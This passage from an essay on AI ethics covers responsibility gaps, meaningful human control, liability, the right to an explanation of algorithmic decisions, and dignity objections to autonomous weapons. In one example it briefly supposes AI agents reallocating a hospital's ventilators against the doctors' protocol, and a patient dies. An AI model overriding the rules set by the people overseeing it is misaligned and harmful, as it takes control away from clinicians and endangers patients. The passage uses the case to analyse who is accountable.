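The gap in active responsibility is partly a lack of knowledge, which explanations can help fill. A doctoral researcher writing for 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, links explanation methods for engineers to this gap. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also describe people who lack the motive or the ability to act well. A manager may sincerely believe that the harm her product does is not her concern. A soldier who knows the law may have too little training on a new weapon, or too little independence to resist a superior who wants him to use it. Neither would change much if the software became easier to understand.

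### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather prevent the responsibility gaps by designing the whole arrangement of people and machines. They rely on Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's 2018 theory of meaningful human control, which sets two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the arrangement must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behavior would change if those reasons changed. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in design or use must understand what the system can and cannot do, know that she is responsible for it, and be able to fulfill that responsibility.

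A system can respond to some human reasons and miss others. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges properly but doesn't follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a drone might hit only enemy fighters and still ruin the commander's plan to win over the town. A full explanation could reveal this failure but would not correct it. Some machines may also meet the tracking condition without any explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a driverless car in its own lane, with signs it can read, could remain under meaningful human control with nobody supervising it. They doubt this is possible on today's battlefields, where a machine can't interpret much of what matters morally.

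Explanation contributes mainly to tracing, which requires somebody to understand the system, though a sound knowledge of its limits may be enough. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed, and the law treated the operator on board as the negligent party. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that some of the blame also belongs to Uber, which was testing features on public roads before they were safe, and to the state authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. That judgement does not depend on an explanation of the software's error.

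Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that in some arrangements no design or explanation can locate responsibility completely. In one of their examples, several AI agents reallocate a hospital's ventilators against the doctors' protocol, and a patient dies. Their mathematical model contains four rules:

- Nobody is responsible without having contributed causally.
- Nobody's responsibility exceeds what she could predict.
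- At least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares account for the whole of the responsibility.

The theorem concerns groups in which humans and AI agents influence each other in a loop. Once the agents' autonomy passes a threshold that can be calculated from the model, no way of assigning responsibility satisfies all four rules. More transparency does not help if the agents remain just as autonomous.

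As a simplified example, suppose that foresight limits the doctors' share of responsibility to 30% and the developers' to 20%, and that nobody else could have foreseen anything. Nobody then bears the other half of the responsibility. The theorem does not cover a single drone that acts alone, because it requires a loop. It also treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided, which Baum and colleagues deny. They think a doctor and a manufacturer can each be fully answerable for the same death, and they do not limit answerability to what a person could foresee. If they are right, the theorem may limit how we can distribute blame, but it does not prevent the patient's family from getting an answer.

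### When explanation moves liability to the doctor

The effect of explanation on blame is also a matter of money in medicine. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, compare the legal position of a doctor who uses an opaque "Oracle" with that of one who uses an explainable "AI Colleague". Let *p* be the probability that the system is right and *L* the cost to the doctor of full liability. If she rejects the Oracle's advice and it was right, she pays *L*. If she follows it and it was wrong, she can point out that the machine agreed with her, or blame the manufacturer, so she pays only a share *s* of *L*. Her expected costs are:

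always following the Oracle: (1 − *p*) × *s* × *L*

always rejecting it: *p* × *L*

The doctor's expected liability is lower if she follows the system than if she rejects its advice whenever *p* is greater than *s* / (1 + *s*). If she would bear half the liability for following a wrong recommendation, this holds for any system that is right more than a third of the time. With a system that is right 92% of the time, her expected liability is 0.04*L* if she always follows it and 0.92*L* if she always rejects it. The model is crude, since a real doctor can follow the system with some patients and overrule it with others. Still, it shows why she might suppress her own judgement to protect herself, which Wei and colleagues regard as a form of defensive medicine.

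With the AI Colleague, the doctor can examine the reasoning as she would a colleague's, so the law can expect her to notice a mistake. If she follows wrong advice, she now pays the whole of *L*. Wei and colleagues argue that this encourages her to think for herself. They rate a doctor's diligence *k* and the system's explainability *E* from 0 to 1, and calculate that she does better to assess each output than to accept them all if

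*k* > (1 − *pE*) / ((1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*)

For a system that is right 70% of the time, the required diligence is about 0.81 when *E* is 0.5 and falls to 0.5 when *E* is 1.

These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observing doctors. One assumption is that clearer explanations help doctors spot errors, but Buijsman concedes that common explanation methods have done little to change how people rely on AI. If the explanations do not help, the doctor takes on the manufacturer's liability for errors she still cannot see. A manufacturer might therefore add explanations mainly to protect itself. As a partial remedy, Wei and colleagues would make the manufacturer liable again if the explanation did not match how the system reached its conclusion and a diligent doctor could not have noticed. The doctor or the patient would have to show the mismatch.

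### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Some writers deny that a responsibility gap exists. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already determines who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Johannes Himmelreich and Daniel Tigard also reject the gap, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that fully autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Filler thinks any gap results from an institution's choice or negligence. He compares the commander to a navy captain who is asleep when negligence causes her ship to hit another. The navy removes her anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her.

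The comparison works well against commanders who blame a machine to avoid responsibility, but less well for errors that no one could have prevented. The captain failed to train her crew, but a commander whose well-tested drone misreads a strange shadow may not have failed at anything. Filler's own rule would keep such cases rare by forbidding many of the weapons that could cause them. He says that a commander may not use a system whose behaviour she cannot reliably understand in the setting where she will use it, and that a simpler, more predictable weapon may be preferable to a more advanced one.

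Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but think them harmless. Peter Königs doubts that they are a real moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report a more detailed argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that we accept that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable care. They think we can accept the same of AI if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Matthias agrees about ordinary accidents. He writes that if a sandstorm causes a technician to lose a remotely controlled Mars vehicle, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

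Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas what it means for AI is the point in dispute. Leaving experts to decide what is feasible might also allow them to excuse themselves. An opaque system makes this worse, because its designers may be unable to tell that it discriminates. Simpson and Müller's argument therefore needs a way to tell an unavoidable accident from a hidden fault. Explanation is one way, and extensive testing may be another.

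John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. The hospital bed is a good candidate. If both patients have an equally strong claim to it, a doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, although she has done nothing wrong. Letting a machine choose, or drawing lots, could spare her this guilt. The case for welcoming a gap is much weaker in a criminal court. A court that sentences an offender tells her that she deserves blame, and it would be odd for the court to say this while nobody takes responsibility for saying it.

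### Liability and responsibility without explanation

The law can compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. Under product liability, manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, because those who profit from a product should bear its costs. A company can also accept liability voluntarily, as one medical device maker has done. In principle, victims can be compensated in these ways even if the system is opaque, but opacity can make this harder in practice. Wei and colleagues note that European law ties a defect to a lack of safety, so people can dispute whether a program that misses a lesion is defective or merely performs badly. They cite a study that found only 547 product-liability cases in 25 European countries between 2000 and 2016. Proving a defect in complicated software is costly, so patients may sue the doctor or the hospital instead.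 Explanations could make defects easier to prove, and so help victims get compensation even when the law does not require fault.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that a rich company can simply pay, and that people who take serious risks escape liability if they cause no provable harm. Money is a better remedy in some settings than others. It can support the family of a patient who died. A woman who spent two extra years in prison because of her postcode would probably also want the court to say that it wronged her. The family of the man on the roof may have no realistic way to sue a foreign army or its suppliers.

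Kiener has proposed that people can take responsibility in advance. The hospital's director, for example, could promise to answer for the bed system's errors as if they were her own. The family would then know whom to turn to, even if no one could explain the system. But the promise does not show that she did anything wrong, so it does not create the kind of blame that Matthias and Sparrow were looking for.

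In a related proposal for weapons, the "moral gambit", the people who design, develop and deploy an autonomous weapon accept moral responsibility beforehand for everything it does, including what they cannot foresee. They must accept it freely and with full knowledge of the risks, so an army cannot order a commander to take the gambit or make it a condition of her rank. Supporters allow the gambit for non-lethal weapons, such as those meant to disable equipment. One of their safeguards is that armies should buy models that people can interpret directly.

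The same supporters reject the gambit for lethal weapons, because the commander would be gambling with other people's lives. A weapon that may unpredictably select civilians as targets does not respect their immunity from attack. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that their opponents will kill them intentionally and within the rules of war, not because a gamble went wrong. Sparrow wrote that the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for their deaths, but on this view accepting responsibility is not enough.

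The objection depends on the weapon being unpredictable. It would not apply to a lethal weapon whose choice of targets people could reliably foresee, even if they could not explain that choice. It may also rule out too much, since a gunner who fires at an enemy position accepts some risk of hitting a civilian. But the gunner knows roughly where a stray shell could land, while the commander may have no idea whom the drone will mistake for a fighter. Explanations of the drone's mistakes in testing could help her foresee such mistakes, which would make her position more like the gunner's.

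## Whether the people affected are owed an explanation

Even if someone accepts responsibility for the court's system, the woman convicted of robbery still does not know why she got six years. Some philosophers hold that she has a right to know, regardless of how accurate the system is or whether anyone is to blame. If they are correct, an opaque system can wrong her even when six years is the appropriate sentence.

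### Informed self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Josef K., who is arrested and eventually executed in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* without ever learning the charge or the rules. Its real-world example is a model that Washington, D.C., used to rate its teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs because of it could find nobody to tell them why.

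Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. To establish a right, she has to show that the limit protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

She has in mind an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's case to decision-makers and navigate their rules. This includes having a say in what the rules are and planning ahead to meet them, for example by studying for a qualification that a job requires. It also includes getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected, since planning makes little sense if they can't be.

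This interest is weighty in institutions that are hierarchical and impossible to avoid. In a hierarchy, a few people decide for many and knowledge is scattered, so those at the top may not know what the people below them need, and those at the bottom may not know the rules. People who could leave would have less to complain about, but nobody can opt out of the criminal courts, and few people can do without hospitals. Vredenburgh adds that punishment is legitimate only if people had the opportunity to avoid it by following the rules.

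She then identifies the explanations that would protect this interest. To contest a decision or comment on a rule, people need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it or for applying it. To plan ahead, they need a causal explanation, which states the rule and what people generally have to do to satisfy it. A prisoner hoping for parole might learn from a causal explanation that the board considers the risk of reoffending, and that prisoners who finish a training course tend to reoffend less.

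Vredenburgh thinks it is not enough to give people evidence that something is wrong, though this would burden institutions less than explaining their decisions. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no father who could do this, and without knowing why employers thought the test relevant, they could not tell whether they had grounds to object.

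The burden of providing explanations is the hardest part of the argument. A simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, a detailed one may make sense only to experts, and tailoring explanations to each person would overburden institutions. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules and free help from experts, such as caseworkers, in using it. She points to an Australian system that sent mistaken notices of welfare debt because it assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Once seasonal workers knew this general method, they could challenge their notices without a record of how the software had processed their files.

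For neural networks, she relies on simpler models that imitate the original, although how faithfully they do so has to be tested in the laboratory. She accepts that some systems may allow only abstract and rather inaccurate descriptions. For such systems, when the stakes are high and the system distributes harms or entitlements, her right forbids opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to comply. She allows more abstraction when the system distributes benefits. A prison sentence is plainly a harm, but the intensive-care bed is harder to classify, because a hospital could call it a scarce benefit while the patient who lost it calls it an entitlement.

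Vredenburgh's right does not require a causal account of one particular decision. A court could therefore violate it even with a fully explained system, if it gave the woman a complete record of the computation but no reason why her postcode should count. The court might come closer to satisfying the right with an opaque system if it could state and defend the rules it applied.

### Trust and consent

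Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from informed consent. When a company asks permission to process someone's data, it explains what it will do, and the person agrees on that basis. With machine learning, the company can't explain much beforehand, because the system adapts to new data in ways nobody can predict. Kim and Routledge conclude that such consent depends on trust, and people can reasonably trust a company only if it is ready to account for itself later.

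They derive two rights from this. Someone whom the system has harmed or wronged can demand a remedial explanation. Anyone whose data the company uses can ask for an updating explanation, to decide whether to keep trusting the company. They compare this person to a patient who agrees to an operation in which surgeons remove some tissue. If researchers later find an unforeseen use for the tissue, the patient should be able to refuse.

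The remedial right to an explanation has its own justification. In 2019 Jamie Hansson received a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's on the Apple Card, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. A company representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge argue that without a specific explanation nobody can tell what needs correcting or who should correct it, and that a genuine apology includes an account of what happened.

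They also show how an explanation of the system in general differs from an explanation of one decision. In the simplest kind of model, the output is a weighted sum:

*y* = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a fact about the person and each *β* is the weight the model gives it. Suppose the court's system used this model and added 24 months for robbery, 60 for a gun, 24 for a knife and 24 for a postcode on the woman's side of the river. A general explanation lists the largest weights, so it would put the gun first. A specific explanation of her sentence lists the largest products of weight and fact. She had no gun, so that product is zero, and her 72 months come equally from the robbery, the knife and the postcode. Only the specific explanation gives her grounds for an appeal. A neural network contains no such short list, and Kim and Routledge warn that even a literal list can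 hide discrimination if one entry is a proxy for another.

Their argument from consent has limited scope, since they concede that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or can justifiably be avoided. Courts imprison defendants and armies attack targets without asking for their consent. The argument suits medicine best, but even there it applies better to the choice of treatment than to the choice between patients. The patient who lost the bed may have agreed to intensive care, but nobody asked him to agree to go without it.

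### The public's claim

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases the duty to explain on the relation between citizens and those who govern them. Power over other people threatens their freedom, their standing as equals and their control over their common life. To justify governing power, the people who hold it must therefore follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it, as well as achieve good results. In his view, that right comes from democratic authorisation. He also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether these standards are met.

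Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. Neither you nor any bystander can tell whether the computer chose him, so Lazar thinks the attempt to give him authority has failed, even if it did choose him.

On this argument, explanations are owed mainly to the political community. If a court reaches a fair sentence by an unauthorised method, the defendant may have no valid complaint, but other citizens do. Officials must be able to explain how the system decides, and must provide explanations when citizens or their representatives ask, but citizens do not need an explanation of every sentence.

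Lazar says they should be able to explain, among other things, the rules the system applies, the evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised it. He says a technical account of the model's inner workings is not essential. This also lets him answer the objection that human judges cannot explain themselves either, since a judge can state the procedure and the evidence without insight into her private motives. But he also wants evidence that a system responds to features that matter, which may be hard to get without examining the model's inner workings.

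Lazar also replies to the argument that a patient would prefer an unexplained treatment that works better. Medicine is special, he says, because trials can measure accuracy, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients have the same interests. When a judge detains someone because an algorithm predicts a new arrest, nobody can check what that person would have done if free. It is doubtful that interests are aligned in the case of the single bed. A doctor choosing a drug wants what her patient wants, but a hospital choosing between two patients cannot act in the interests of both. Lazar's concession that medicine may use opaque systems therefore applies better to treatment than to rationing.

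Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, agrees that the public has a claim to an explanation but thinks the usual kinds serve it badly. A counterfactual explanation tells someone which change in her circumstances would have produced a different result. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents they can keep their child if they move to a new home. The parents learn how to keep their child, but the state gains power over where they live, and they cannot judge whether the advice makes sense. Disclosing technical details instead gives power to the experts who interpret them, who often work for the firms that built the system. Pamuk would have officials justify what the system aims at and how it distributes benefits and burdens. In the court example, officials would publicly defend the use of postcodes instead of telling the woman that she would have got four years if she lived across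 the river.

### Whether such explanations exist

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations these arguments require. She argues that an explanation should at least identify something that made a difference to the decision, at the level of detail the person needs. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history, that fact made the difference, but the applicant may reasonably want to know why. A loan history might show that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might merely correlate with being well off, which would be a less fair basis for the decision.

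Taylor's first doubt is practical, since researchers disagree about whether anyone can reliably find such factors in complex systems. The engineers who changed the woman's file one entry at a time found one without examining the network's inner workings. But Lazar points out that models are good at inferring race from other data, so changing a single entry may not reveal the influence of race. The test also cannot show what the postcode stands for. Successful interpretability research might reveal both, and if a system were fully explained, we would know both by definition.

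Taylor's other doubt would remain even after such success. People sometimes want reasons, and Taylor thinks asking a machine for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud to explain why it rained. Vredenburgh's right partly escapes this objection because it requires the reasons for a rule, which the institution using the system can give. Taylor replies that institutions often keep their reasons secret too. That is true, but an institution can be ordered to disclose its reasons, whereas a machine has none to disclose. This answer to Taylor fails only if the institution never had a reason for the rule, because training produced the rule and nobody examined it. In that case the woman has still learned something important, that the institution had no reason for the rule behind her sentence.

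Taylor also thinks a right to explanation would be a radical burden, exposing banks, hospitals and police forces to far more scrutiny than their human employees ever faced. She proposes judging systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act, however the system works internally. She admits it is unclear how well this would protect people's control over their own lives. Judging a system by its outcomes also wouldn't tell an individual defendant whether it treated her fairly, just as a table of average sentences wouldn't.

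### Whether a right is the best means

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider several versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, to an explanation based on reasons all citizens could accept, and to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what its supporters want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions elsewhere in public policy.

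The complaint about unequal treatment does not apply to Vredenburgh, whose right to an explanation covers opaque bureaucracies equally. The objection that other means work better is more serious. Testing, for example, may find more of a hospital's errors than explanations would. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. That may be true of software decisions about loans, adverts and job applications taken together. It is less convincing for prison sentences, where a hidden reason can add years to someone's sentence and the cases come from a single institution. Even if there is no general right to an explanation, their argument is compatible with a narrower one in criminal courts.

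Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that people's interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to a full explanation. They say an explanation helps people speak for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. But in some settings decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. Cordasco and Véliz argue that reliability and verifiability then conflict with accuracy, for people as well as for AI, so requiring full explanations would make decisions worse. Where people do have a claim to a full explanation, they think it rests on legality, fairness or trust.

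Suppose the hospital's system has found that a faint pattern in pulse and blood values, which no medical guideline mentions, predicts recovery. The hospital could restrict the system to signs that doctors already recognise, so that a patient's advocate could check its reasons, but the hospital would then save fewer lives.

This conflict affects the three cases differently. A criminal court is supposed to apply criteria that the law has already fixed. If its system discovers a new reason for imprisoning people longer, suppressing that reason is no loss, because nobody could have known of it when the crime took place. In medicine, discovering new criteria is often the point of using AI. The drone falls in between, because the law defines who is a lawful target but the software has to discover what such a person looks like from above. The fully explained system is assumed to be as accurate as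 the opaque one, so the argument bears on whether anyone could build it, not on how valuable its explanations would be.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that people are owed more than an explanation. Decision-makers also owe them duties of consideration, which govern both what decision-makers believe and how they act. A judge deciding a woman's case, for instance, should learn the relevant facts about her and give her interests their proper weight. If the system's assessment left out the fact that she was caring for a sick parent, a perfect explanation would reveal the omission, but only after the failure to consider her. Some opaque systems may also prevent their users from knowing whether they have met these duties.

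### The defendant, the patient and the man on the roof

The woman in court has the strongest claim to an explanation. She cannot leave the institution, it is harming her on purpose, and she can act on what she learns. Her lawyer can challenge the use of postcodes and ask a higher court for a shorter term. Vredenburgh cautions that an explanation cannot overturn a decision unless there is an appeals process, and that an appeals process is of little use to people who don't know whether they have grounds to appeal. If the court explained its sentences but there were no appeals, the woman would learn little more than that it had treated her unjustly.

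A patient who is advised to have surgery can refuse it or ask another doctor. To do that, he needs to know what the operation is likely to do for him and how it compares with the alternatives, which the hospital may be able to tell him even if the system that suggested it is opaque. But the patient who lost the bed may be unconscious, refusal is pointless because he wants the treatment, and a second opinion may come too late. He also can't improve his health in time to meet the criteria. He can do little to advocate for himself, so this falls mostly to others. The public can debate the hospital's rules for allocating beds before anyone falls ill, and his family can demand a review afterwards.

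An explanation is no use to the man carrying a pipe on the roof once the drone has killed him. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* bases its objection to opacity on people's ability to shape their own lives, which he has lost. An explanation in advance might have helped. If he had known that the drone classified any long object at shoulder height as a rifle, he could have put down the pipe. But publishing that rule would help enemy fighters disguise themselves, and it would make builders and farmers responsible for not being mistaken for fighters. Above all, he needed someone to take care in judging whether he was a fighter, as a duty of consideration would require.

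Other people may have claims arising from his death. Lazar says that an army need not explain its decisions to its adversaries, since that would undermine its aims, but must explain them, in a secure setting, to the elected representatives of its own public, because it acts in that public's name and with its resources. This duty does not cover the dead man's family, who belong to another political community and never authorised the army. But if he was a civilian, neither he nor his family were the army's adversaries, so Lazar's reason for withholding an explanation does not fully apply to them. Their claim is better understood as a claim to remedy. As with the credit card, nobody can put a wrong right or properly apologise for it without finding out what happened, whether or not the victim consented to anything.

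A court investigating the strike also needs an explanation, to decide whether anyone broke the law. It may need more detail than the family wants, and it can inspect secret records that they cannot. The army could therefore give investigators a technical account, justify its targeting rules to parliament, and tell the family plainly what the drone mistook their relative for. None of these explanations would give the man any control over what happened to him, which self-advocacy was meant to protect.

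### Whether an explanation makes delegation permissible

Suppose the court does everything these writers ask. It publishes the sentencing rules and the reasons for them, stops using postcodes, explains each sentence truthfully and pays for an advocate to help every defendant. The woman can no longer complain that the court withheld information from her, but she can still complain that six years is too long, that the legislature never approved sentencing by machine, or that the system ignored her sick parent.

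Vredenburgh's right limits what institutions may do, so respecting it removes one reason against delegation but does not justify delegation in every other respect. Similarly, Lazar treats explanation as a way for citizens to find out whether power is legitimate, and sometimes they will find that it is not. An accurate account of the Australian debt system revealed a method that the government should not have been using, and giving that account to recipients of the notices did not make the notices lawful.

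An explanation would make delegation permissible only if the lack of one were the last remaining objection. That might be true of some treatment choices in a hospital, if trials had shown that the system was accurate and patients could refuse its recommendations but had no reasons to weigh. The robbery sentence would still need lawful authority, a fair term and proper consideration of the woman's circumstances. The man on the roof gains almost nothing from a right to an explanation of the strike, so respecting that right cannot make it permissible for a machine to kill him.

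## Human dignity and the objection to machines deciding at all

Suppose the drone makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, a commander answers for what it does, and investigators can read a true account of every shot. Many opponents of autonomous weapons would still want to ban them, often because they think a machine offends human dignity when it chooses whom to kill. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns separates whether machines can choose targets as well as people do from whether they should. Heyns, who had called for national moratoria on such weapons in a 2013 report to the United Nations, concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not kill people even if they would save many lives.

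Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sorts the objections to autonomous weapons into three groups. The first concerns what the technology can do, such as whether it can tell fighters from civilians. The second, which includes the arguments from dignity, is deontological, meaning that it appeals to duties and rights that hold whatever the results. The third concerns peace, since a government that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily. Interpretability could help with the technical objections, because engineers who understand a weapon can correct it, but it would do little to make war less likely. Its effect on the dignity objections depends on which of several meanings of dignity people have in mind.

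Suppose now that the man on the roof really is an enemy fighter, eating breakfast with his rifle against the wall, and that the drone identifies him correctly. The laws of war generally allow soldiers to attack an enemy fighter even when he is not threatening anyone, so killing him is lawful. If it is still wrong for the drone to kill him, the reason must be that a machine made the choice.

### Understanding what it means to kill

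Heyns thinks that machines, by their nature, cannot understand the importance of life, though he concedes that some soldiers also fail to understand it. The legal right to life forbids "arbitrary" killing, and he follows the philosopher Peter Asaro in holding that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has deliberated about it. On this view, people have no authority to kill without deliberating, so they cannot delegate such authority to a machine.

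A full explanation of the drone's decision would not meet this objection, because no person would have considered whether the man at breakfast should die. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Asaro also objects that machines cannot give reasons for their actions. Better explanations might change that, but the drone would still not value the man's life.

Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not before every shot. He might accept a weapon that enters a building to kill one commander, if a human has identified the commander and the weapon strikes soon after its release. He would not accept the same software if it were sent over a town to find fighters on its own. The difference is how much the humans leave undecided, which could be a great deal even if they understood the software perfectly.

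Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that soldiers always meet the standard either. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet and released their bombs over coordinates they had received, without seeing the people they hit. He finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was foremost in their minds. A defender of the objection can reply that the pilots were at least able to think about it, but this lowers the standard. If dignity requires only that somebody involved can understand what killing means, the commander who launches the drone meets that requirement too.

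### Reducing a person to data

Heyns also objects that an autonomous weapon reduces people to the zeros and ones of digital code, when they are entitled to be taken seriously as separate and irreplaceable individuals. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, illustrates this objection with a derelict building full of vermin that carry a lethal disease. Few people would mind if a robot decided which animals to kill. The fear is that an army treats people like vermin when it sends a robot against them.

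Interpretability could weaken one version of this complaint. A drone that takes any long object for a rifle works from a very crude picture of a person. Engineers who discovered this could build a drone that also responds to whether a person is wounded or trying to surrender. No amount of added detail will satisfy someone who objects to calculation as such.

That more radical version is hard to confine to AI. Leveringhaus describes an artillery operator who fires a shell towards enemy positions. Nobody may ever know why the shell killed one soldier and not another, beyond the fact that he was a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus thinks it is no greater insult to an enemy fighter if a drone picks him out of three, even if nobody can find out why. So he does not regard opacity as an affront, at least when the targets are lawful.

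The comparison does not cover civilians, who have a claim not to be attacked deliberately. If the drone picks out a civilian, the reason matters a great deal. The comparison also does not prove that artillery is acceptable. Leveringhaus recognises that one could instead conclude that all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism rather than a ban on one kind of weapon.

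### The possibility of mercy

The man at breakfast may hope that whoever is aiming at him will let him live. Heyns grants that targets seldom have a real chance of this in modern war, but thinks that losing even the hope would make the world bleaker. At present, the law must permit a killing in war, and a human being must also find it warranted. Autonomous weapons remove the second requirement. As an example of human restraint, Heyns cites Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a high decoration, but he escorted it to safety.

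Leveringhaus makes a similar point without appealing to dignity. Soldiers have often declined to fire on the enemy even under orders, but a drone that has selected its target will carry out its programming. He does not think an enemy fighter has a right to mercy. Killing him is permissible, but sparing him might still be better. Since no right is at stake, saving enough lives could justify giving up the human ability to refuse. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) raises the related possibility that weapons could clash with the humanitarian spirit behind the laws of war because they comply with those laws strictly.

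An army could set its drones to spare fighters who pose no immediate threat, and outsiders with access to a full and accurate explanation of the drones' decisions could check that the setting works. The explanation cannot make a drone merciful, but it could support this substitute for mercy. The man eating breakfast would then be spared because of a policy rather than because someone responded to him, which Heyns might regard as a loss. But the policy could well protect more people than the chance of meeting an enemy who shows mercy, as Stigler did.

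Human discretion leaves a soldier as free to feel hatred as to feel pity. Heyns accepts that machines may avoid atrocities that people commit out of fear or revenge. If the argument from mercy is about how many people survive, those atrocities count too, and the argument might then favour the machine. Comparing the number of survivors does not settle the argument if it is instead about the hope of reaching another human being.

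### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's earlier argument concerned responsibility, but his later work draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even enemies stand in a relationship as persons. A soldier who respects this relationship acknowledges his target as a human being and attacks him because of something that makes him a legitimate target. If the drone chooses the target, nobody stands in that relationship to the man it kills. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, similarly suggests that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them.

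Sparrow sees a difficulty with his own argument. One can regard the drone as the commander's tool, and then the relationship holds between her and the man on the roof. She doesn't know who he is, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom she will kill either. Sparrow therefore relies instead on what using such a weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for his humanity. Sparrow thinks the widespread revulsion at killer robots shows that people understand their use in the same way.

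This version of the objection depends on attitudes that could change, as Sparrow admits. Better explanations might reduce people's revulsion if it comes from not knowing what the machine will do or why, but not if they would recoil just as much from a fully explained drone. Even if the revulsion remained, a shared feeling about what shows respect seems a weak reason to use soldiers who would kill more civilians than the machines would.

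The Strategy Bridge holds that people who act on a system's output but still make the decision to kill preserve respect for those affected. Whether this is true in practice depends on how they decide. Schwarz and Renic, who oppose autonomous weapons, cite a targeting process in which one person could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An officer working at that speed is like the judge with sixty prison terms to approve in a morning. To consider the man at all, she would need time and some explanation of why the system picked him. So the demand for a human decision may be impossible to satisfy without some explanation, though even a full explanation would not satisfy it on its own.

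### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) support the common aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules for a computer to follow. This objection has less force against neural networks, because no programmer writes their rules.

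The other objection applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake. Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who joins a just war because most of the enemy's soldiers belong to an ethnic group he hates. He kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill, yet his motive seems to make his conduct worse. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys the same laws but is not moved by moral considerations. A state that chose to fight its wars with sociopaths would be doing something troubling, even though armies may find it hard to keep out every such recruit. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it cannot act for moral reasons.

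Purves and colleagues rely on philosophical accounts of what it is to take something as a reason. On one account, a person must have something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of an act. On another, the fact must seem important to her when she thinks about the act. They hold that machines cannot take something as a reason in either sense.

Suppose engineers find a signal in the drone's network that becomes strong when someone surrenders. The drone shoots at people with raised hands when the engineers suppress the signal, and holds fire when they restore it. They also find that skin colour and dress make no difference to whether it fires. They now know that a morally relevant consideration affects what the drone does and that some irrelevant ones do not.

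This would answer the comparison with the racist, whose case is disturbing because he acts on the wrong consideration. The drone might even be easier to trust than a soldier in this respect, because investigators could inspect what drives its actions if it were fully explained. Some writers think the law of war should ignore soldiers' intentions because they are so hard to establish.

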